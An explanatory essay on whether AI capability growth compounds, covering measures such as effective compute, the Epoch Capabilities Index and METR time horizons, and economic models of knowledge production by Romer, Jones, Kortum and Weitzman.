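# Does AI Capability Compound? New Knowledge, Growth Multipliers and Step Changes

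## Growth rates, multipliers and the measures of AI capability

The capability of an AI system is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Developers raise it mainly by spending more computation on training and by finding better training methods. A better method can act as a multiplier, giving the same result with a third or a tenth of the computation. It can also make the next method easier or harder to find, most directly when the improved system helps with the research. Growth compounds when the level already reached helps produce the next increase. Several measures of AI capability have risen suddenly in recent years, and researchers disagree about whether compounding contributed much. Growing budgets, an occasional large discovery and the way tests are scored might explain the rises instead.

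The practical reason to ask whether AI capability compounds is forecasting. Two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI systems, wrote in July that they study AI-driven research because any assessment of risk depends on how capable future systems will be. Capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and the researchers want to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate.

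A sudden advance can raise the level of a quantity without changing its growth rate. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and one discovery multiplies it by four overnight. If the old rate then resumes, the quantity stays two years ahead of its former schedule. A thousandfold rise, which is about ten doublings, takes eight years instead of ten. Now suppose the discovery causes no immediate jump but cuts the doubling time to six months. The thousandfold rise then takes five years, and the lead over the old schedule keeps widening. The overnight jump still gives the higher level for the first two years. After one year it has produced an eightfold rise, compared with fourfold from the faster rate, and the two paths meet after two years at sixteen times the starting level.

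### Linear, exponential and faster growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor also rises. In the table, all three start at 1 and grow by the same amount in the first year.

| Year | Linear (add 1 each year) | Exponential (double each year) | Faster than exponential (×2, then ×3, ×4, ×5, ×6) |
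|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal differences. Linear growth is a straight line, while exponential and faster-than-exponential growth both curve upward and are hard to tell apart on separate charts. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this axis because every doubling has the same height. Linear growth flattens out, and faster-than-exponential growth still curves upward because each year's step is taller than the last.

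The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. It is constant in exponential growth and shrinks in faster-than-exponential growth. A quantity that triples every year has a doubling time of about seven and a half months. A multiplier is the factor by which one advance raises a quantity, and it has no unit of time. Converting a multiplier into "years of progress" therefore requires a doubling time. An eightfold advance is three doublings, which amounts to eighteen months of progress if the quantity doubles every six months and three years if it doubles every year.

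### Growth from outside and growth from within

A straight line on a logarithmic axis shows that growth is exponential. It does not show why.

Two hypothetical research programmes each start with a stock of useful knowledge of 1. In the first, each year's addition to knowledge is twice that year's budget, which starts at 1 and triples every year because the funders choose to triple it. In the second, the budget never changes, but each year's addition is twice the existing knowledge, because researchers use what they know to find out more. Only the second programme's knowledge compounds, but in both programmes knowledge goes 1, 3, 9, 27, so no statistical analysis of the curve alone could tell them apart.

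A change in the outside input distinguishes the two versions. If the funders in the budget-driven version stop raising the budget once it reaches 27, in the fourth year, knowledge grows by 54 that year and every year after. It goes from 27 to 81, 135 and 189, which is linear growth. In the self-driven version, knowledge goes on to 81, 243 and 729 with no extra money. Identifying which kind of growth is at work therefore requires looking at the inputs too, ideally over a period when they departed from their usual trend.

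There have been few such periods in AI, since nearly everything has grown together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) charts OpenAI's total research computation from 2018 to 2025 beside the time horizon of AI agents, METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI system can complete. On a logarithmic axis, both series are roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope. The paper adds a theoretical model in which the growth rate of computation causes proportional growth in the time horizon, so a slowdown in computation would also slow capability. This budget-driven reading may be right, but its causal claim comes from the model. The lines would also be parallel if gains in capability led to further gains at a similar rate while budgets happened to rise at the same time.

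### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles if a new method reaches that level with half the operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

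Suppose a laboratory trained its last model with 10²⁵ operations and trains the next with 10²⁶, ten times as many. Its researchers have also found methods that need only a quarter of the operations for a given result, a multiplier of 4. Effective compute has therefore risen by a factor of 10 × 4 = 40. The new model should be about as capable as one trained by the old methods with 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

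*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, where effective compute is the amount needed to reach the same capability with 2012 methods. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms gave a gain of around 22,000 times, while physical compute grew about a million times. Multiplied together, these come to about 22 billion, or roughly ten factors of ten, six of which came from physical compute. The paper's figures extrapolate fitted doubling times over the whole period, and it calls the resulting picture stylised.

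The multiplication is accurate only if a method saves the same share of compute at every model size. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, lists this assumption among the concept's weaknesses and gives the example of an innovation that might save a factor of two on a very small model and a factor of ten on an enormous one. A single number also doesn't distinguish between reducing the compute needed for an existing capability and reaching a new one, and these may progress at different speeds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations do save more compute at larger scale, which makes the measured rate of progress depend strongly on which older algorithm is used as the reference. Effective compute is still the best available common measure for hardware and ideas, but a figure of "40 times" has an exact meaning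 only when the scale and starting method are stated.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the 50% time horizon

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. The two most widely used long-run measures of the resulting capability are an index and a length of time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests scored from 0% to 100%) into a single score. One benchmark cannot cover a long period, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the top. To link benchmarks together, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With α set to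 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. The paper finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI later extended the index to 41 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both of their tests. The scores determine only relative positions, because adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every C and D by a constant and dividing every α by it. Epoch AI therefore set the zero and the unit by convention, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores shift slightly as new results come in, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a change of method to a Bayesian model.

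METR's 50% time horizon expresses AI capability in human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine-learning research, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length t, and estimated the length of tasks without timings. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the team fitted the equation p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; the agent usually finishes them much sooner. An agent's chance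 of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated with new measurements, describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to METR, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

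Neither measure assumes a growth curve, so the shape of each trend is a finding. Ho and colleagues used no dates or compute figures in their fit, and Kwa and colleagues used release dates only afterwards, to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025 (a hyperbola grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a finite date), and the exponential fitted much better than either. These findings don't settle what the shapes mean, because the ECI frontier rises in a roughly straight line on an ordinary axis, while the time horizon does so only on a logarithmic one.

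Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F by C = k log F + b, where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each family trained with one recipe. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to C, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the paper's scale. A better algorithm raises b, which has the same effect on C as multiplying F by some factor, so C follows the logarithm of effective compute. As effective compute grows from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, C rises in equal steps, to 0.39, 0.77 and 1.16 above its starting point. If effective compute grows exponentially and k stays constant, C therefore rises in a straight line over time. The estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so the size of the steps is much less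 certain than whether they are equal.

The time horizon is related to the index in a similar way. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with C, which accounted for 85% of its variation (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a climb from 130 to 150 corresponds to four doublings, or a sixteenfold rise in hours, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on which measure is used.

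### Faster on which scale

Neither measure has a natural unit of intelligence, so "faster" always means faster on a stated scale. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but cautions that other things people care about may not rise linearly with its points. A growth rate is informative only as a ratio to another rate on the same scale. Epoch AI reports, for instance, that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The rate for models without that training is 6 points a year, less than half as fast on this index.

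For the same reason, anyone testing for acceleration must first choose a scale. Epoch AI tested for it by comparing straight lines with hyperbolic curves on the ECI and on the logarithm of the time horizon. In that test, a straight line on the logarithm counted as steady progress, although it means exponential growth when the horizon is measured in hours.

Equal multipliers on the time horizon need not be equal advances either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In METR's equation, a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes people. They replaced the line with a flexible rising curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. A move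 from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. They do not dispute the exponential trend. Their model also gives each system an ability score, and when they rescaled those scores without converting them back into human time, the results were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's chart may thus be a good measure of ability on these tasks but a less good measure of time horizons in hours.

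In a January note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon measure's main authors wrote that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. His reason is that a system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more work. He also thinks there is a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon. If so, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. That could happen while effective compute kept growing at the same rate, so the horizon in hours would accelerate without any acceleration in the inputs.

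## Models in which knowledge produces more knowledge

The research programme whose knowledge tripled every year on a fixed budget has a well-known counterpart in economics. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) tried to explain why an hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a century earlier. It attributed the increase to the accumulation of designs, which are instructions for turning raw materials into something useful.

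Any number of people can use a design at once, which isn't true of a machine or a skilled worker. Economists call such goods nonrival. In Romer's example, a firm that wants to double its output of computer disk drives has to build a second factory and hire a second workforce, but it can use the same design in both factories. Researchers can likewise all draw on every earlier design at once. A patent stops competitors from selling the inventor's product, but they can still study it and apply what they learn to a different one.

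Romer therefore made the stock of designs an input to the production of new designs:

dA/dt = δ · H · A

Here A is the number of designs so far, dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it, H is the human capital in research (roughly, the number of researchers weighted by their education), and δ is a constant that describes how productive they are. An engineer today may have the same schooling as an engineer a hundred years ago. In this equation today's engineer still produces more, in exact proportion to the designs that have piled up in between. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

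(dA/dt) / A = δ · H

A has dropped out, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth without end.

Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result" of his model, because it depends on the productivity of researchers rising in exact proportion to A. If their productivity rose less than proportionally, people would gradually leave research for manufacturing and growth would slow. He chose proportionality partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no recent evidence that opportunities for research were shrinking. He thought this kind of theory could not resolve the empirical question of whether they were shrinking.

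### Jones's objection and the two exponents

The same equation implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect. Romer held total human capital fixed in his model, but the actual research workforce was expanding fast, so according to his equation growth should have accelerated.

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) compared this prediction with the record of industrialised economies and rejected it. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, yet productivity growth had not risen. If growth had started at 2% a year, Romer's equation would have put it above 10% by the end of the period. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) reported that the share of American workers in research and development tripled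 between 1950 and 1993, while growth stayed near 2% a year.

*Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a more general form of the argument from another of Jones's 1995 papers. American growth rates show no large and lasting changes, so anything that a theory says determines growth must show none either, unless a change in another determinant happened to offset it.

Jones kept most of Romer's framework and dropped the exact proportionality. His modified equation is

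dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ

where R is research effort, in units that make a separate constant unnecessary. The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity: the percentage by which the flow of new knowledge rises when effort rises by 1%, with existing knowledge unchanged. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as many, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work.

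The exponent φ (phi) is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to existing knowledge, with effort unchanged. At φ = 0.5, doubling A makes the same researchers 1.41 times as productive. At φ = 0, past discoveries make no difference, so a physicist would discover as much in a year today as a century ago. If φ is negative, research gets harder as knowledge grows because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. In Romer's model, both exponents equal 1.

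Knowledge compounds whenever φ is above zero, because existing knowledge then helps people discover more. For the growth rate to hold steady with no increase in effort, compounding must be much stronger, with φ at 1.

### Three regimes at constant effort

Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate g:

g = R^λ · A^(φ−1)

If R is constant, only the second factor changes as knowledge accumulates. When φ is below 1, its exponent is negative, so the growth rate falls as A rises. When φ equals 1, the factor is always 1 and growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, every increase in A raises the growth rate, so growth accelerates on its own.

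The full path follows from a short calculation. By the chain rule, the quantity A^(1−φ) changes at the rate (1−φ) · A^(−φ) · dA/dt. Substituting Jones's equation for dA/dt leaves (1−φ) · R^λ, which is constant, so A^(1−φ) follows a straight line. If A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is g₀, then for any φ other than 1

A(t) = [1 + (1−φ) · g₀ · t]^(1/(1−φ))

At an initial growth rate of ln 3 a year (about 1.10), a quantity triples in a year if the rate stays constant.

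| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 10 | 81 | about 38,000 |

The three columns are close together after one year and far apart after three. At φ = 0.5 the formula reduces to (1 + 0.55t)², so knowledge grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line but slower than any exponential. At φ = 1.2 the expression in brackets is 1 − 0.22t, which reaches zero after about 4.6 years, when A becomes infinite.

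A quantity can become infinite on a particular date if its doubling times shrink fast enough. At φ = 1.2 the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.6 years. At φ = 1 every doubling takes about seven and a half months. At φ = 0.5 the first doubling takes nine months and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before.

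No real stock of knowledge becomes infinite, so an exponent above 1 cannot hold indefinitely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply Jones's model to AI, with algorithmic efficiency as A. They point out that the elasticities may change and that growth that accelerates at one time need not accelerate for ever. They also describe exponential growth at constant effort as a knife-edge, because it requires φ to be exactly 1.

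Jones argued in a later essay that growth theorists should give a reason for assuming an exact value. Every model of sustained growth must contain a quantity that grows in proportion to itself. He thought the reason was clear for population, because people reproduce in proportion to their number, so he assumed proportionality there instead of in the equation for technological progress.

### Growth after a jump

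Under the formula for g, a discovery that doubles A overnight, with effort unchanged, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(φ−1). The growth rate falls to 0.71 times its previous value if φ = 0.5, stays the same if φ = 1 and rises to 1.15 times its previous value if φ = 1.2.

The size of the jump is therefore not evidence about φ, since a discovery that multiplies knowledge by two or by ten can happen in any of the three regimes. A jump in the level of knowledge must be followed by faster growth, with inputs unchanged, to count as evidence of compounding strong enough to accelerate growth.

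At constant effort, the model's growth rate depends on A alone, so a jump in A from 4 to 8 produces the same growth rate as a gradual rise to 8. An observer could in principle learn as much from a smooth trend, but a jump has the advantage of changing A before budgets have had time to respond.

In practice budgets do respond, so the comparison needs a correction. If research effort has risen by a factor r, the model predicts that a doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by r^λ · 2^(φ−1). Suppose a field grows 20% faster after such a discovery, but investors have meanwhile raised research effort by 50%. With λ = 1, the extra effort alone would have made growth 50% faster, so the new knowledge multiplied the growth rate by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, which implies a φ of about 0.68. With λ = 0.5, the same figures imply a φ of about 0.97. Growth can therefore speed up even when φ is below 1, meaning that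 new knowledge makes the next percentage gain harder.

The effect is also small when φ is near 1. At φ = 1.2, a doubling changes the growth rate by only 15%, so an observer needs precise growth rates from before and after to detect the change. A tenfold jump would change the growth rate by 58%, which would be much easier to detect.

If growth doesn't accelerate after a jump in A, φ could still be high. In Romer's model, firms use a design to make a product, and researchers also learn from it. A discovery might be very valuable to firms, but researchers might learn little from it. It would then raise measured A without raising the knowledge that enters the research equation, and growth would stay the same whatever the value of φ. One jump without acceleration is therefore weaker evidence against a high φ than several such jumps.

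The test also requires a quantity whose ratios are meaningful, such as algorithmic efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index follows the logarithm of effective compute, so the corresponding comparison is between points gained per year before and after the jump.

### Steady growth from rising effort

When φ is below 1, growing effort can offset the falling productivity of research. For g to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(1−φ). If effort grows at the rate n, this means λ · n = (1−φ) · g, or

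g = λ · n / (1−φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, knowledge grows at twice the rate of effort. To keep tripling its knowledge every year, a programme must therefore multiply its effort by √3 each year, an increase of 73%. Its knowledge then grows from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, as in Romer's model with a constant workforce. If the funders hold effort at the level reached after three years, knowledge grows from 27 to 65, 119 and 189 over the next three years, where Romer's model would give 81, 243 and 729.

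Growth also returns to this rate after a disturbance. When growth is above the rate, A^(1−φ) rises faster than R^λ and pulls growth down. When growth is below it, the reverse happens. If λ is 1, a single doubling of effort, on top of its normal growth, doubles the growth rate at first. The extra growth then fades, leaving knowledge permanently four times as high as it would have been (with φ = 0.5). For a while, an observer could mistake the extra growth for a lasting change of slope.

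*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) states that long-run economic growth equals the growth rate of research effort times the degree of increasing returns. The degree of increasing returns is how much more than proportionally output rises when all inputs, including ideas, increase together. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because new ideas come from deliberate research, but the long-run growth rate depends on the growth of research effort, and ultimately on population.

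Growth can stay steady for a long time even when its sources will eventually run out. In his 2002 growth accounting for the United States, Jones attributed 30% of growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising education and 50% to rising research intensity worldwide. Only 10 to 20% came from population growth in the countries that produce ideas. Years of schooling and the share of people in research cannot rise indefinitely, so on his account the United States grew faster than its long-run rate for four decades, with no visible change in the trend.

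### Research productivity in semiconductors and elsewhere

Jones's evidence came from whole economies, which make more kinds of product as they grow. If researchers spread themselves over all of these products, the effort devoted to any one may not have increased, and Romer's proportionality could still hold within each product line. American productivity data for 1964 to 2001 fit models in which research effort per establishment, rather than total effort, drives growth.

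In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined individual products, industries and firms, where this explanation applies less easily. For each, they divided the growth rate by the effective number of researchers and called the result research productivity. They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that rising salaries would not look like rising effort. In Romer's equation, research productivity is the constant δ. A decline in it does not by itself show that φ is below 1, because when λ is below 1, research productivity falls as effort rises, even at φ = 1. But if effort rises for decades and growth does not speed up, φ must be below 1, provided the measures are right.

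Semiconductors are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. The team added up research spending by Intel, other chip makers and their equipment suppliers. The same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has fallen by the same factor, or roughly 7% a year.

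Bloom and colleagues found that across the American economy, effective research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double just as often to keep growth constant. They also found declining research productivity in crop yields, medical research and a large sample of firms.

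The chip figures allow a rough estimate of φ. Density doubled every two years for forty years, which is 20 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold over that time, so each doubling took about 16% more researchers than the last. If λ is 1, then 2^(1−φ) = 1.16, and φ is about 0.8. If λ is 0.5, φ is about 0.9. For any positive λ, φ is below 1, because if φ were 1, rising effort would have made growth speed up instead of staying steady.

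The estimates imply a φ of about −2 for the whole economy. Research productivity fell at a broadly similar yearly rate for chips and for the whole economy, but chip density rose a millionfold while the economy's productivity roughly tripled. The economy therefore lost a comparable share of its research productivity over a far smaller advance in knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the elasticity as well below 1 in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is a strong description of the exponent of 0.8 for chips.

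The exponent φ also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Measuring chip progress by the number of transistors along one edge of a chip halves the number of doublings in the same history and gives a φ of about 0.6. Such a change of unit cannot move φ from below 1 to above it, so the sign of the effect on growth is much more certain than the value of φ.

### Objections to the measurements

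In this analysis, "harder" means that a given percentage gain takes more researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions why percentage gains should be the standard. Chip density is a million times what it was in the early 1970s, with 18 times the researchers, so each researcher now adds tens of thousands of times as many transistors per chip. In absolute terms, accumulated knowledge has made researchers enormously more productive, as one would expect with φ at 0.8. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it does not affect the use of the data here, because whether growth is accelerating or slowing is measured in percentages.

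Others concern how to measure ideas. For the whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. It also reflects things other than knowledge. Jones notes elsewhere that it falls when an economy allocates resources badly, so a change in how well markets work could look like a change in the supply of ideas. Transistor density is more concrete but narrower. Chip researchers also work on power consumption, reliability and new kinds of processor, so counting all their effort as work on density makes them appear less productive than they are.

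Research spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. Firms may relabel ordinary engineering as research, and dividing spending by an average wage misses changes in how good the researchers are. These errors could reconcile the semiconductor data with φ = 1 only if they grew over time until they accounted for the entire 18-fold increase, because a constant overstatement would leave the trend unchanged. Duplication between competing laboratories is a more serious problem because it lowers λ, which brings the estimate of φ closer to 1.

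### When knowledge raises the effort

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that particular countries have grown exponentially at a near-constant rate for about two centuries. In contrast to the steady American trend, the growth rate of world output per person has risen since 1500.

This history does not require φ to be above 1. In a 2001 model of the very long run, Jones had population respond to technology. More people produced more ideas, and better technology allowed the population to grow further. Each discovery therefore raised R as well as A, and the combined feedback could accelerate growth even though the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries was too weak to do so alone. AI systems that carry out research would be another way for knowledge to raise research effort. Institutions also play a large role in the model. In its simulations,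 the rising share of output that went to inventors was arguably the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth.

The feedback through population has since weakened. Women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. Jones finds that if the world's population shrinks instead of levelling off, standard growth models predict that living standards will stagnate, because knowledge stops growing exponentially when there are ever fewer people to look for ideas.

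## Models in which discoveries come in uneven sizes

Jones's research equation produces a smooth curve at every value of φ, even those above 1, so it can't produce an overnight doubling unless one is added as an assumption. Predicting how often a single discovery will double a field's performance also requires a probability distribution for the sizes of discoveries.

### Research as a search for records

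Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled research as repeated sampling. Each idea is a technique whose quality is drawn at random from a distribution of possible techniques. Firms use only the best technique found so far, so a new idea has no effect unless it is better than all the earlier ones.

How often a new idea sets a record does not depend on the shape of the distribution. If the draws are independent, the latest of n ideas is as likely as any other to be the best, so its chance of being a record is 1/n, or 1% for the hundredth idea. The expected number of records among the first n ideas is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for a thousand ideas and 14.4 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds about 2.3 records.

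A research workforce of constant size therefore sets records less and less often, while one that grows exponentially sets them at a constant rate. Kortum wanted to explain the second pattern. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) recounts that American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, although far more people were doing research by 1985.

### Heavy tails and thin tails

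How far a record exceeds the last one depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes the rare, very good ideas. Kortum used a Pareto tail, in which the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is x^(−α) for any x above 1. The larger the exponent α, the rarer the outstanding ideas. If the current record is x and a new idea has just beaten it, the chance that the new idea is at least twice as good is

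(2x)^(−α) / x^(−α) = 2^(−α)

and x has dropped out. The chance is 50% at α = 1 and 12.5% at α = 3, whether the field is young or old. For a tenfold improvement, the chances are 10% and 0.1%.

With a thinner tail, the average percentage gain from a new record shrinks as quality rises. In an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and a new record beats the last one by 1 unit on average, whatever the level. That gain doubles a quality of 1 but adds only 10% to a quality of 10. The table gives the chance that a new record is at least twice as good as the old one.

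| Old record | Pareto tail, α = 1 | Pareto tail, α = 3 | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.005% |

Kortum chose the Pareto tail because no other would fit the facts he was explaining. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows exponentially, the average patent must raise productivity by a constant percentage. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), he proved that only a Pareto distribution makes the percentage gain independent of the level already reached.

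The same version can be used to estimate α roughly. Productivity in the model grows at 1/α times the growth rate of the stock of past research, and econometric estimates of that ratio were generally below 0.1. Taken literally, this puts α above 10, so fewer than one record in a thousand would be at least double the previous one. But the estimates come from the effect of research spending on productivity, not from the observed sizes of discoveries. Kortum also found that with such values, industrial research would account for only 10 to 20% of productivity growth.

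Under a Pareto tail, progress is uneven even if discoveries don't feed back into research. Over any ten successive records, the largest improvement accounts on average for 29% of the total progress, measured in doublings. That is about three times an even share, and it holds for every α. In fields where a few innovations account for most of the gains, such as algorithmic efficiency in AI, an unchanging distribution may explain part of the concentration.

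### What the record model leaves out

The best of K draws from a Pareto tail with exponent α rises roughly as K^(1/α), so doubling the record takes twice as many draws in total at α = 1 and eight times as many at α = 3. In Jones's research equation with λ = 1, this corresponds to φ = 1 − α, which is always below 1. Past discoveries raise the standard that the next one has to beat, but they do not help anyone find it.

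An α of 3 would match the φ of about −2 that Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply for the whole American economy. The model does not fit semiconductors, because their φ of 0.8 would require an α of 0.2. At that value, half of all new records would improve on the previous one by a factor of 32 or more, but chip density rose through a long run of modest improvements. Chip researchers therefore cannot have been drawing ideas from an unchanging distribution, and what they learned must have made later ideas better or easier to find.

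Kortum left out such spillovers to keep the model simple, but suggested that successful research could shift the whole distribution of undiscovered techniques. He added in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that if the spillovers were too strong, the model could no longer account for the decline in patents per researcher.

### Old ideas as ingredients

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Each new idea can be paired with every existing one, so the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of ideas.

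In a simple example, a field starts with 100 ideas, its researchers try every new pair in each period, and 1% of the pairs yield a new idea. Over seven periods, the number of ideas rises to 150, 211, 322, 615, 1,990, 19,900 and about 2 million. It grows by roughly half in each of the first three periods and a hundredfold in the seventh, even though no individual discovery is large and the researchers follow the same procedure throughout. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's model, has a similar example in which growth looks roughly exponential through the fifth period and accelerates sharply in the sixth.

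Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people make new goods by combining or modifying earlier ones, as humans have done for at least 200,000 years. This process is certain to produce a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff. So a lasting change in the rate of progress can start without an exceptional discovery.

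The explosion requires someone to test every pair, which takes about 196 million tests in the seventh period of the example. If the field can run only a million tests per period, researchers find 10,000 ideas per period once they reach that limit, and growth becomes linear. Weitzman likewise concluded that the economy's ultimate limit is the capacity to turn a mass of potential ideas into usable ones. Once that limit binds, more combinations do not raise the growth rate, a result Jones calls "somewhat disappointing and puzzling".

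### Many draws from a thin tail

Jones combined Weitzman's model of recombination with Kortum's model of record draws. In Jones's model, a recipe is any selection from N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Each recipe's quality is a random draw, and most recipes are bad. Unlike Kortum, Jones used thin-tailed distributions.

If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best of K recipes rises with the logarithm of K. If K grows exponentially, the best recipe improves by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth falls. But if recipes are combinations of N ingredients, K is 2^N and its logarithm is proportional to N. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes, twenty about a million and thirty about a billion, and the quality of the best recipe rises roughly in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. If N grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe does too,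 even without a Pareto tail.

Even with combinations, long-run growth depends on a growing number of researchers, because the number of ingredients they have evaluated follows Jones's earlier equation with φ below 1. Growth also depends on the shape of the tail. With the same combinatorial number of draws, a lognormal tail, somewhat heavier than an exponential one, makes the growth rate itself rise. The much thinner Gompertz tail, which demographers use to model life expectancy, gives only linear growth.

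The two models predict different trends in patent counts. Records in Kortum's model are proportional improvements, so a constant number per year is enough for exponential growth. In Jones's model each record is a smaller percentage gain than the last, so the number per year has to grow to sustain exponential growth. By the time Jones looked at the data, annual patent counts were no longer flat. The United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them of American origin. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this increase would have made economic growth eight times as fast.

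Legal changes after 1980 may have altered what counts as a patent, so Jones also examined breakthrough patents, which other economists had identified by analysing patent texts. The number of breakthrough patents per year rose more than twentyfold over the century, though it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980. He considers the evidence more consistent with thin tails but says all the measures are imperfect. His model also treats recipes as independent draws, although recipes that share most of their ingredients are probably similar in quality.

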